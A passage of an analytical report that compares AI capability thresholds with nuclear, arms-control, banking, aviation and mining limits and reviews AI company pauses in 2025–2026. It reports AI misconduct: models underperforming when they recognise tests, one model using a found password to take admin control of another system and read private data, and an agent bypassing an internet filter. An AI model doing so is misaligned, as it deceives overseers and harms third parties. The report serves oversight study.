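Nuclear engineers did not always use these methods. According to ISA, an instrument engineers' society that began reviewing the problem in 1975, some early trip settings were equal to the licence limit, with no apparent allowance for error. Others were so close to the end of an instrument's range that drift could carry them beyond it and prevent the trip (ISA, 2000).

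Operators can also change a limit, but the change leaves a record. Dominion raised North Anna's analytical limit for high pressure from 2,381.3 to 2,391.3 psi, and its report lists the revision and cites the technical document behind it. Under the old limit, with the same uncertainty, the highest permissible setting would have been 2,360.4 psi, almost exactly the setting in use. Readers can see how much margin the change added and ask whether the new analysis justified it.

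### Performance indicators and their colours

The NRC also tracks how well each plant runs. One indicator counts unplanned shutdowns, or scrams, over the previous four quarters, scaled to 7,000 hours with the reactor critical (sustaining a chain reaction). The bands below come from *The Thresholds of Performance Indicator*, published by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which uses the same values as the NRC, and the consequences come from the NRC itself.

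| Colour | Scrams per 7,000 critical hours | Average time between scrams at the lower edge | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3 | No lower edge | Normal inspections |
| White | Over 3 | 97 days | The NRC may increase its oversight |
| Yellow | Over 6 | 49 days | The NRC must take specific action |
| Red | Over 25 | 12 days | The NRC considers the loss of safety margin unacceptable |

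Operators submit the data every quarter, and NRC inspectors check it, according to the NRC's *PI Summary*. The first consequence is mild. When the Callaway plant in Missouri moved into closer oversight in 2021, it faced more inspections and a check on its repairs, the trade site GlobalSpec reports. Callaway had had three unplanned scrams in 2020 and had run for fewer hours than usual. Three scrams in a full year of operation would give a rate of 2.4, which is green, but three in fewer than 7,000 hours give a rate above 3, which is outside the green band.

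Some indicators have no yellow or red band because the NRC could not tie them directly to data on risk. For scrams with complications, the only threshold identifies plants that do worse than the rest of the industry, so it would miss a decline that affected every plant at once. An AI threshold based on comparison with other companies would have the same weakness.

The indicators give weak early warning. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that fewer than 1% of readings since 2001 had been outside green. It also reported the NRC's concern that some indicators did little to identify struggling plants early. Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose a plant that runs all year averages one scram per 7,000 hours, and its true rate then doubles. Its indicator would turn white only if it had at least four scrams in a year, and the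 chance of that is about 24%.

Counting scrams might also discourage operators from shutting down when they should. In 2000 some in the industry told the NRC that including manual scrams could send the wrong message. An AI company that reports its pauses as failures could similarly discourage staff from stopping a training run when they should.

### Davis-Besse: a later date and a hidden hole

In 2001, inspectors at another American plant found dangerous cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the plants most likely to have the same problem to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the two sides then agreed that it would shut down on 16 February.

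The inspection that followed found that boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel, which was much worse than cracks. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding back the high-pressure water.

The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary. A confirmed leak from a nozzle would have required a shutdown within hours, but nobody had confirmed one. The licence also limited leakage from unidentified sources to one gallon a minute. The measured rate stayed well below that, and the plant's performance indicators were green.

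Workers had seen other signs, such as boric acid deposits on the lid and rust that clogged air filters so fast that staff had to replace them every few days. No threshold applied to filters, and people found other explanations.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had given considerable weight to the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that it had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting, when the law required only a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. AI developers face the same choice about the burden of proof, and the NRC made the wrong choice despite having full legal authority.

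The later date allowed the reactor to run for nearly seven more weeks. The damage had been growing for years, so the delay was not the main cause of the hole, but the lining could have burst during those weeks. A fixed repair time works well once somebody has found the broken pump, but it gives little protection if nobody has looked. Negotiating a later inspection date also delays the start of the repair period.

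### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. Because designers could not predict a weapon's yield exactly, the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

They also planned to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and the yields of some past explosions, which would have helped each side interpret the other's tests. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990. Both governments said from 1976 that they would respect the limit, and for more than a decade they applied it without this data.

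American analysts had to estimate Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. A larger explosion makes a larger wave, and the magnitude rises roughly with the logarithm of the yield. A simplified version of the formula for the American test site in Nevada is

magnitude = 4.0 + 0.8 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A 150-kiloton test there has a magnitude of about 5.74. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, an error of just 0.24 doubles or halves the estimated yield.

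*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), explains what a factor-of-two uncertainty means. If analysts estimate a yield of 150 kilotons, there is a 95% chance that the true yield is between 75 and 300. A 300-kiloton explosion would have only about a 2.5% chance of appearing to be at or below 150, though critics of the treaty sometimes took the uncertainty to mean that the Soviet Union could safely test at 300.

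The uncertainty also made compliant tests look like violations. If a country carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about ten of the estimates would be above the limit, and there would be a 79% chance of at least one above 250 kilotons. To keep the chance of a false accusation to no more than 2.5% per test, the other side could only act on estimates above 300 kilotons. It would then miss half of all tests that really were 300 kilotons.

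### How geology made the tests look bigger

Yield estimates were also subject to systematic error. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is on older, colder rock that transmits them better. An explosion there produced a seismic magnitude about 0.35 higher than an explosion of the same yield in Nevada. If analysts put the magnitude of a 150-kiloton Soviet test into the Nevada formula without a correction, they would get about 410 kilotons.

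Analysts knew about the effect but disagreed about its size, and too small a correction made every large Soviet test look like a violation. More tests could not solve this, because averaging reduces random error but not bias. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation" of the limit, while admitting the evidence was ambiguous. Many seismologists thought the correction was too small. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which reportedly cut its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth.

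OTA looked at the whole pattern of estimates rather than the highest ones and found it consistent with Soviet compliance with the 150-kiloton limit, given the known uncertainty. It also thought combining several types of seismic wave could reduce the uncertainty factor to about 1.5, and calibration explosions of known yield could reduce it to about 1.3. The same approach would help in assessing AI companies, since a run of estimates just over a limit may come from a biased test as easily as from a dishonest company.

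### Measuring an explosion on site

In August and September 1988 the two countries carried out the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. The American method, CORRTEX, recorded how fast the shock wave crushed and shortened a cable in a hole close to the bomb. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the speed gives an estimate of the yield that does not depend on rock hundreds of miles away.

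The American government estimated CORRTEX's uncertainty at a factor of about 1.3 for large tests. At that precision, the measured yield needed for an accusation would fall from 300 kilotons to 195. The experiment also let seismologists compare a Soviet explosion's yield, measured on site, with the seismic waves recorded abroad. The results supported a substantial correction for geology.

A new protocol to the treaty, signed in June 1990, gave each side the right to make on-site measurements of tests planned above 50 kilotons. Both countries ratified the treaty, and it entered into force that December. By then the Soviet Union had conducted its last test, so the Americans never used these rights at a Soviet site. The experiment showed that better access could narrow a dispute that statistics alone had not settled. But that access also depended on improved political relations, since the cable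 method had been available for years before Moscow let Americans use it.

### Which conditions hold for AI tests

These limits worked best under six conditions, and even the treaty did not meet them all.

| Condition | Reactor pressure trip | Test yields after 1988 | AI capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number measures the thing the limit is about | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Testers know how large the error is | Yes, from calibration | Mostly, from explosions of known yield | Only part of it |
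| The thing measured cannot distort the result | Yes | Mostly | No |
| There is time to respond after a reading | Yes | Yes | Not if the developer sets the limit too high |
| The response is fixed in advance | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| An outsider can enforce it | Yes | No | Rarely |

AI testers can estimate the error that comes from using a limited number of tasks, as METR does with its confidence intervals. They know much less about the errors from poor elicitation or from a model that underperforms on purpose. To measure these, a developer could train models to have a certain ability and hide it, then ask outside testers to find it. Enough trials would show how often testers miss a hidden ability. This miss rate would be AI's closest equivalent to a nuclear explosion of known yield, but it would apply only to the kinds of hiding that developers had thought to train.

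A correction for AI evaluations would also go out of date faster than one for nuclear tests. The rock under Semipalatinsk stays the same from one test to the next, so one well-measured explosion helps to interpret many others. The difference in scores between a standard harness and a company's own can change with every model, so outside testers would have to recalibrate for each major release. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how large that difference can be.

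Countries could also try to deceive seismologists by testing in a large underground cavity, which makes the seismic waves much weaker, but a cavity big enough to hide a test above 150 kilotons would be impractical to build. An AI model can underperform on an evaluation without any such construction, and nobody has shown that an ability becomes harder to hide as it grows.

The last two conditions depend less on measurement. A developer could already name the test, the value, the error allowance and the number of days it has to respond, as a reactor licence does. A government could require the developer to get its permission before restarting. Davis-Besse shows that these rules would also need inspections on fixed dates, which the developer could not negotiate away when they became expensive.

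## How emissions, bank, aircraft and mine-safety limits were gamed

Reactor engineers and seismologists mostly had to deal with honest error. When a limit costs a company money, its staff may also game it by changing the measurement, the classification or the timing so that the company appears to meet the limit while the risk remains. Gaming can involve fraud, but a convenient mistake that nobody checks has the same effect. A carmaker, banks, an aircraft manufacturer and mine operators have all gamed limits. English hospitals also adjusted their work to fit a limit, but their patients seem to have benefited.

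### Volkswagen's diesel software

American rules allowed Volkswagen's diesel cars to emit up to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) a mile. Regulators tested the cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit, or about 2.8 grams a mile. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, gives a range of 10 to 40 times and reports that Volkswagen had put the software in nearly half a million cars in the United States.

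The evidence came from road tests, since the cars would have passed any number of laboratory tests. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that in 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured higher NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but California's regulators tested the repaired cars and still found too much NOx. The company admitted what the software did only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015, according to its page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

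A week later the EPA told all manufacturers that it would add tests designed to look for such software, as The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reports. It kept the details secret so that nobody could program a car to recognise the tests. From 2017 the European Union made manufacturers test new models on the road with portable equipment. At first it let diesels emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit in these tests, partly because portable equipment is less accurate. Although this limit was nominally looser, it was much stricter in practice, because many earlier diesels had emitted several times the laboratory limit on the road. Cars approved under the new test emitted far less.

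### JPMorgan's new risk model

Banks limit their traders using value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a given time. If a bank's one-day VaR is $100 million at 99% confidence, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, but the figure does not show how much more.

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, pushed the bank over its company-wide value-at-risk (VaR) limit for four days in a row. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in 2013 that managers temporarily raised the limit and hurried a new model through approval. At the end of the month, the new model cut the unit's VaR overnight from $132 million to $66 million. That put the unit well inside its own limit, and its traders kept adding to their positions. They eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

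JPMorgan's own review found that staff ran the model on spreadsheets and copied in data by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values, when the modeller had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the spreadsheet gave 2/10, or 20%, instead of 2/5, or 40%. The mistake probably made prices look about half as volatile as they were.

It may have been an honest mistake. The bank had begun work on the new model before the breach, and some staff thought the old one exaggerated the risk. But managers who wanted a lower figure had little reason to question it. They only needed to ask why the estimated risk had halved overnight when the traders had not sold half their positions.

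In April, journalists reported on the unit's very large positions. On 10 May JPMorgan disclosed heavy losses, went back to the old model and restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The following year, American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million, roughly 15% of what it had lost. An easy safeguard against a repeat is to run the old and new models side by side for several months and apply the limit to whichever figure is higher.

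### What back-testing catches

Regulators already checked VaR models by back-testing them. A bank compares each day's trading result with the VaR it had reported, and every loss larger than the VaR counts as an exception. At 99% confidence, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, about a year. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, sorts banks into three zones by their number of exceptions. The zones and multipliers below come from the current rules, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes. A bank with a higher multiplier must hold more capital against trading losses. The two right-hand columns show how often a bank would fall in each zone if its daily results followed a normal distribution.

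| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Accurate model | Model that reports 20% too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89% | 11% |
| Amber (once called yellow) | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 11% | 63% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 26% |

An accurate model almost never lands in the red zone, but it has about a one-in-nine chance of landing in the amber zone by bad luck. For this reason, *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, from the Saudi central bank's (SAMA's) version of the rules, encourages a bank in the amber zone to present more information about its model before anyone acts.

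Back-testing catches large understatements of VaR but often misses small ones. On the same assumption, a bank that reported half its true VaR would have about 31 exceptions a year, while a bank that reported 10% too little would still have a 52% chance of staying in the green zone.

The penalty is also weak, because the top multiplier is only a third higher than the bottom one. A bank that halved its reported risk and received the top multiplier would still hold a third less capital than an honest bank. A regulator can stop a bank in the red zone from using its own model, and that threat probably matters more than the multiplier.

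Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for signs that banks use this leeway. They collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in America, Canada and Europe, covering 2002 to 2013. A bank that takes more risk should report a correspondingly higher VaR and so should not have more exceptions. Exceptions are therefore a fairly clear sign that a bank has under-reported its risk.

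The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the expected 0.63, but the rate rose from 0.09 in 2002–06 to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–09. Models across the industry failed to predict the crisis, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity (the owners' money that absorbs losses) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. Banks short of equity gain most from reporting less risk because raising new capital is expensive for them.

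An innocent explanation is that weak banks also have weak models. To test this, the researchers compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank's fifth exception raises the current multiplier by 13%, while its sixth adds less than 4%, so a bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid another and a bank with five has much less reason. The models of banks just above and just below the line are unlikely to differ much in quality, yet the banks just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter.

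This is strong circumstantial evidence, although 16 banks is a small group and no bank admitted it. Begley and colleagues also found a likely method. VaR normally rises after markets have been volatile, but it rose less at banks that were short of equity, which suggests that those banks chose volatility figures that lowered their reported risk. The link between low equity and exceptions was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is the study's most worrying result for any system of self-reporting. At such times, a bank cares far more about capital today than about a penalty next year. If it treats a dollar saved now as worth three dollars later, a penalty of twice the saving won't deter it even if detection is certain.

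Many large banks had also weakened back-testing by counting fees and other income as trading results. Suppose a bank's VaR is $10 million and its positions lose $11 million on a day when it earns $2 million in fees. It records a loss of only $9 million, so there is no exception. According to the BIS, the Basel rules now require banks to calculate the result both from what they actually earned and from what their positions would have earned if nobody had traded, and to use whichever gives more exceptions. Each trading desk must also pass its own tests before it may use an internal model, according to Better Regulation's *MAR32 Internal models approach* (2020), so one desk's profits can no longer hide another's losses. America and the European Union have been slow to apply these desk-level rules, so it is too early to judge them.

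### The training category of the Boeing 737 MAX

When an airline buys a new version of a plane its pilots already fly, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much extra training they need. The more the new version differs from the old, the higher the level of training. For the 737 MAX, Boeing wanted nothing above Level B, which pilots could complete on a computer without time in a flight simulator. Simulator training would have made the plane less attractive to airlines, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required it.

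The limit here was a category, and the FAA put the MAX in Level B after measuring the difference between the planes largely from what Boeing told it. One difference was MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. Boeing first designed it for a rare high-speed manoeuvre, then extended it to low speeds, such as those shortly after take-off. The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived the FAA's training group about the speed range in which MCAS could operate. According to a Justice Department statement quoted by The Gate, a travel blog, the group deleted all mention of MCAS from its final report in July 2017, and the manuals therefore left it out too.

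Other Boeing employees had told a separate FAA group about the wider speed range. That group decided whether the plane was safe to fly, and it had different staff and managers. Boeing could therefore be open with one FAA group while two of its pilots misled the other.

The training group learned the truth about MCAS after a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Michigan Public (2021) reports that most pilots had not known until then that the system existed. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the deaths to 346. Simulator training might not have saved either crew, because the more basic fault was in the design. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and one false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. But an honest account of the system would have given the training group a reason to ask how it could fail.

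American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, and the FAA required simulator training before pilots could fly the plane again. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. No MAX has crashed in the same way since, though the redesign probably contributed more to that than the disclosure rule did.

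The attempt to change Boeing itself was less successful. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Less than a tenth of that was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. In May 2024 the Department of Justice found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Prosecutors later dropped the case under a new agreement, which lawyers for some of the victims' families called "unprecedented", as American Machinist reports. Prosecutors tried only one individual, one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

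### Coal mines that sampled their own dust

Coal dust causes black lung, an incurable disease that slowly destroys the lungs. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) limits how much of the finest dust mine air can contain, but mine operators themselves take most of the air samples used to check compliance.

The old rules let a mine operator choose to take dust samples on a day when the mine produced half its usual amount of coal. If dust rises in proportion to production, a mine with 2.8 milligrams per cubic metre on a full day would have measured 1.4 on such a day, below the limit of 2. Operators also averaged five readings. Four readings of 1.2 and one of 4.5 average 1.86, so the mine would have complied even though one miner had breathed more than twice the limit.

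Some mine operators broke the rules outright instead of using loopholes. Prosecutors charged nine former supervisors and safety officers at Armstrong Coal in Kentucky with dust-monitor tampering. One, a safety director, admitted ordering workers to remove sampling equipment before it had taken full readings, according to Insurance Journal's *Former Kentucky Mine Safety Director Pleads Guilty to Dust Monitor Tampering* (2021).

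In 2014 MSHA's *Lowering Miners' Exposure to Respirable Coal Mine Dust* closed several of these gaps. The rule lowered the main limit to 1.5 milligrams, required sampling over the full shift at close to normal production, and made operators act on a single high reading. It also let MSHA inspectors enforce the limit with a sample from one shift. Underground mines had to switch to continuous monitors, worn by miners, that show the dust level during the shift so people can act on a bad reading the same day.

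After a year, MSHA (2016) declared that miners were better protected than ever and that the results showed compliance was achievable. The agency was judging its own rule, largely with samples that operators had collected. Lower readings could have come from cleaner air or from better cheating. Disease rates cannot yet show which, because black lung takes many years to develop.

Later prosecutions show that operators learned to manipulate the new monitors. One mine had to sample 15 consecutive shifts every quarter. According to the Department of Justice, its owner programmed the monitors to switch off after nine hours of a ten-hour shift, and its underground foreman took them off miners whose readings were approaching the limit. The foreman's method distorted the data more because it selectively removed the worst readings.

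Another Kentucky company, Black Diamond Coal, submitted results on 6 and 7 October 2020 that were so low that MSHA became suspicious. Inspectors arrived on 8 October and found the monitor running above ground in a first-aid trailer. A forensic analysis confirmed that it had not moved in days, the Department of Justice reported. About a week later, a sample from the company's mining machine was well above the limit, according to WFPL, a Kentucky radio station.

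People could still leave the new monitor in a trailer, but its records helped to prove that someone had. The company was caught because an official thought a result looked suspiciously good and inspectors turned up the next day. Random visits would catch other companies more slowly. If a mine has a 1-in-20 chance of being inspected each quarter and cheats every quarter, it has a 64% chance of being caught within five years, and its miners breathe the dust until then.

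MSHA once proposed to end operators' compliance sampling in underground coal mines but never did, and its *1219-0011 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) confirms that operators still take the quarterly samples. Having government inspectors take them all would cost more, but operators would no longer measure their own compliance, a weakness that the other reforms have only worked around.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

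From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients, later 95%, within four hours of arrival. Managers could lose their jobs if they missed the target, according to the NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. Hospitals recorded the times themselves. One study of nine hospitals, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found that the share of patients who left within four hours ranged from 76% to 95% before the target and from 86% to 99% afterwards.

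Without a target, the number of patients who leave in each ten-minute period should fall smoothly as the wait gets longer. In England it jumped just before four hours and dropped sharply just after, so staff were clearly timing departures to meet the target. They also admitted more patients to wards, which ended the recorded wait whether or not the patient needed a bed.

The four-hour target helped patients, although the bunching of waits just before the limit looks like gaming and critics called the target arbitrary. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that the target cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes and reduced mortality by 14%. The paper estimated how long waits would have been without the target by extending the smooth part of the curve through the four-hour mark, then compared patients' actual treatment and survival with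 what that curve implied.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that the target led to around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone. The extra treatment cost between £20,000 and £30,000 for each additional year of healthy life, about what the health service routinely pays for new medicines. These figures depend on the estimated curve, since nobody can observe the same hospitals without the target.

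Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have saved those lives. In a VoxEU article, the researchers say the shorter waits are the more likely explanation, because deaths fell most among the kinds of patient whose waits fell most, and did not fall more where admissions had risen. They accept that this comparison does not prove the cause. In *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, Black (2022) argues against NHS England's plan to abolish the target, citing a separate study of two years of complete official data. That study found that waits much longer than four hours noticeably raise mortality among patients who are then admitted.

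The four-hour target did good because waiting was itself part of the danger. A nurse who hurries a patient through at three hours and 55 minutes to protect the hospital's figures has still shortened the wait. By contrast, JPMorgan's traders were no safer when a spreadsheet halved their VaR, and putting a dust monitor in a trailer did not protect miners' lungs. Before setting a limit, a regulator can ask what would happen if everyone did the least that would satisfy it. If the risk would still fall, some bunching just inside the limit is worth accepting.

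Even this target shares a flaw with the banks' yellow zone. Once a patient has waited more than four hours, the hospital has missed the target, and staff have no further reason under it to hurry. A second limit at 12 hours, or a published average wait, restores some of the pressure. The target also could not add beds or doctors. England last met the 95% standard in 2015 and has since worked towards lower interim goals.

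### Matching remedies to the kind of gaming

These cases cover five kinds of gaming. A company can use several at once, as some coal operators did by choosing both the shift and the miner.

| Kind of gaming | Remedy and how it fared | The same move with an AI threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the test (Volkswagen) | Road tests exposed the software and led to cleaner cars | A model recognises an evaluation and underperforms, by itself or because its developer trained it to |
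| Changing the model (JPMorgan) | Back-testing catches large understatements but misses small ones | A developer adopts a new benchmark or scoring rule just as scores on the old one approach the threshold |
| Reclassifying (Boeing, and banks that counted fees as trading results) | Boeing's deception came out only after a crash; the two-way count makes the fee trick much harder | A developer presents a far more capable model as a minor update, or automated research as product work, so that lighter rules apply |
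| Controlling the sample (coal mines) | Continuous monitors failed to stop it; suspicious officials and quick inspections caught some offenders | A developer chooses which tasks, logs or versions of the model an evaluator sees |
| Timing (English hospitals) | The target worked despite the bunching, because shorter waits helped patients | A developer runs its tests just before the last stage of training, which takes the model over the threshold |

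The remedies that worked best gave regulators a second measurement that the company could not easily control, such as NOx emissions on public roads or actual losses in a bank's accounts. Coal mine inspectors had to collect this second measurement themselves. Boeing's training category had no such check, and regulators got the missing information from the crashes.

For the worst harms, an AI threshold is in much the same position as Boeing's category, because an attack is an unacceptable way to learn that a biological test was too easy. Smaller failures are more common, and regulators could treat them as banks treat exceptions. If a company rated a model as unable to break into hardened systems and the model then broke into one, the break-in would count against the company's tests as well as the model. After enough exceptions, the company would have to lower its warning lines or hand the testing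 to someone else. The count would be unreliable if only the company kept it, because the company could reclassify a break-in as a fault in the test environment.

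## What AI companies did when triggers were reached or rewritten

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI acted five times because they believed they had reached, or might have reached, one of their thresholds. They also slowed or stopped part of their work eight times, but only once clearly because of a written threshold. Most of the other cases resulted from security incidents or management's judgement. Anthropic also rewrote its policy several times, and critics accuse it of moving the thresholds as its models approach them.

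### Twelve cases

In each case the company judged its own models, although outsiders had sometimes tested them first.

| Date | What the company did | What set it off | How long work stopped | Did a written threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic added its third-level (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | It could not rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold | No pause announced | Yes |
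| July 2025 | OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biology | Precaution | No pause announced | Yes |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber | Precaution | No pause announced | Yes |
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from general release | Mainly its hacking ability | About four months | Apparently not |
| August 2026 | Anthropic suspended some cyber tests and riskier training | Its models had broken into outside systems | Several weeks | No |
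| August 2026 | OpenAI stopped work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet new controls, and rated the model Critical on 1 September | It could not rule out the Critical level | Until the work met the controls | Yes |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training and held back its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack and concern about Astra | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | Partly |
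| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got past an internet filter | No end date announced | No |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The October release did not go ahead | No |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic declared its acceleration threshold met | It expected progress to double | No pause required | Yes |
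| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model | Management's judgement | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | No |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic held back general release of some newer models | Its misuse filters needed to improve | Until they do | Apparently not |

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 was over the threshold, though it had not established that it was. OpenAI likewise said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the relevant threshold. In these first three cases, the company released its model with extra safeguards, as its framework required.

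The acceleration threshold also led to safeguards rather than a pause, and critics wanted much more. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that eight days after the declaration, the Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself in a published statement. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused the company of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was its competitive advantage. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as making self-improvement the core of the business plan. If so, Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to keep the consequences of this threshold mild.

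Astra is the only case where a written threshold clearly delayed work, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level. The reasons for the other August pauses are less clear. *Path to Astra* and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describe a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) intended for deployment, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. OpenAI was simultaneously dealing with the Hugging Face attack and the possibility that Astra was Critical, and either could have been enough to prompt these pauses.

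Anthropic's August suspension followed four incidents during cybersecurity tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. In one incident, a model working on an impossible task found a stored password, used it to become an administrator of someone else's system and read a person's private data.

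News reports disagreed about what prompted OpenAI's September pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes it to an agent that bypassed a filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but did not name a test or a date. It had presumably resumed some of the work by 17 November, when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Techkoll.

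Capability thresholds could not have caught the September problems, because they measure what a model can do, and OpenAI already knew that its models could use the internet and break into systems. The worry was that the models did so without permission. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on the same point, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A framework could set a threshold on behaviour for this, such as how often a model exceeds its instructions in a fixed set of tests, though a model that recognised the tests could behave better in them.

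The count of one clear case in eight understates the effect of thresholds. If a threshold prompts a company to prepare its safeguards in advance, the company will have no reason to pause when a model crosses it. The three precautionary releases may be examples of this. Still, anyone using the written thresholds to predict when these companies would stop would have missed most of the stoppages. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

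### The February 2026 rewrite

In version 3.0 of its policy, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to pause when it could not meet a model's safety requirements. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as a set of more flexible responses. Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model only while the company has a significant lead over its competitors.

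Anthropic gave several reasons. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company should not bind itself in advance. Anthropic had also found its old capability levels ambiguous.

These problems call for different changes. Ambiguous levels need better definitions. Competition justifies a condition about what competitors are doing, which is roughly what Anthropic adopted. But neither problem is a good reason to drop a pause for inadequate security. If Anthropic pauses until thieves can no longer steal its model, that model is safer whatever OpenAI or Google does. The best counterargument is that protection against a determined state might take years to build, and a less careful company could be well ahead by then.

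Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, lists the rewrite among reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. He objects that Anthropic abandoned any commitment to slow or stop on its own when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints the list and Amodei's reply, which cites costly decisions including the Mythos delay, very aggressive biological filters and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were very costly for Anthropic, but thinks it had little choice in several cases.

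Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. But it doesn't replace the old commitment, because nobody outside the company could have used the list to predict the next delay. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This promise to pause has no threshold, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that he was wrong.

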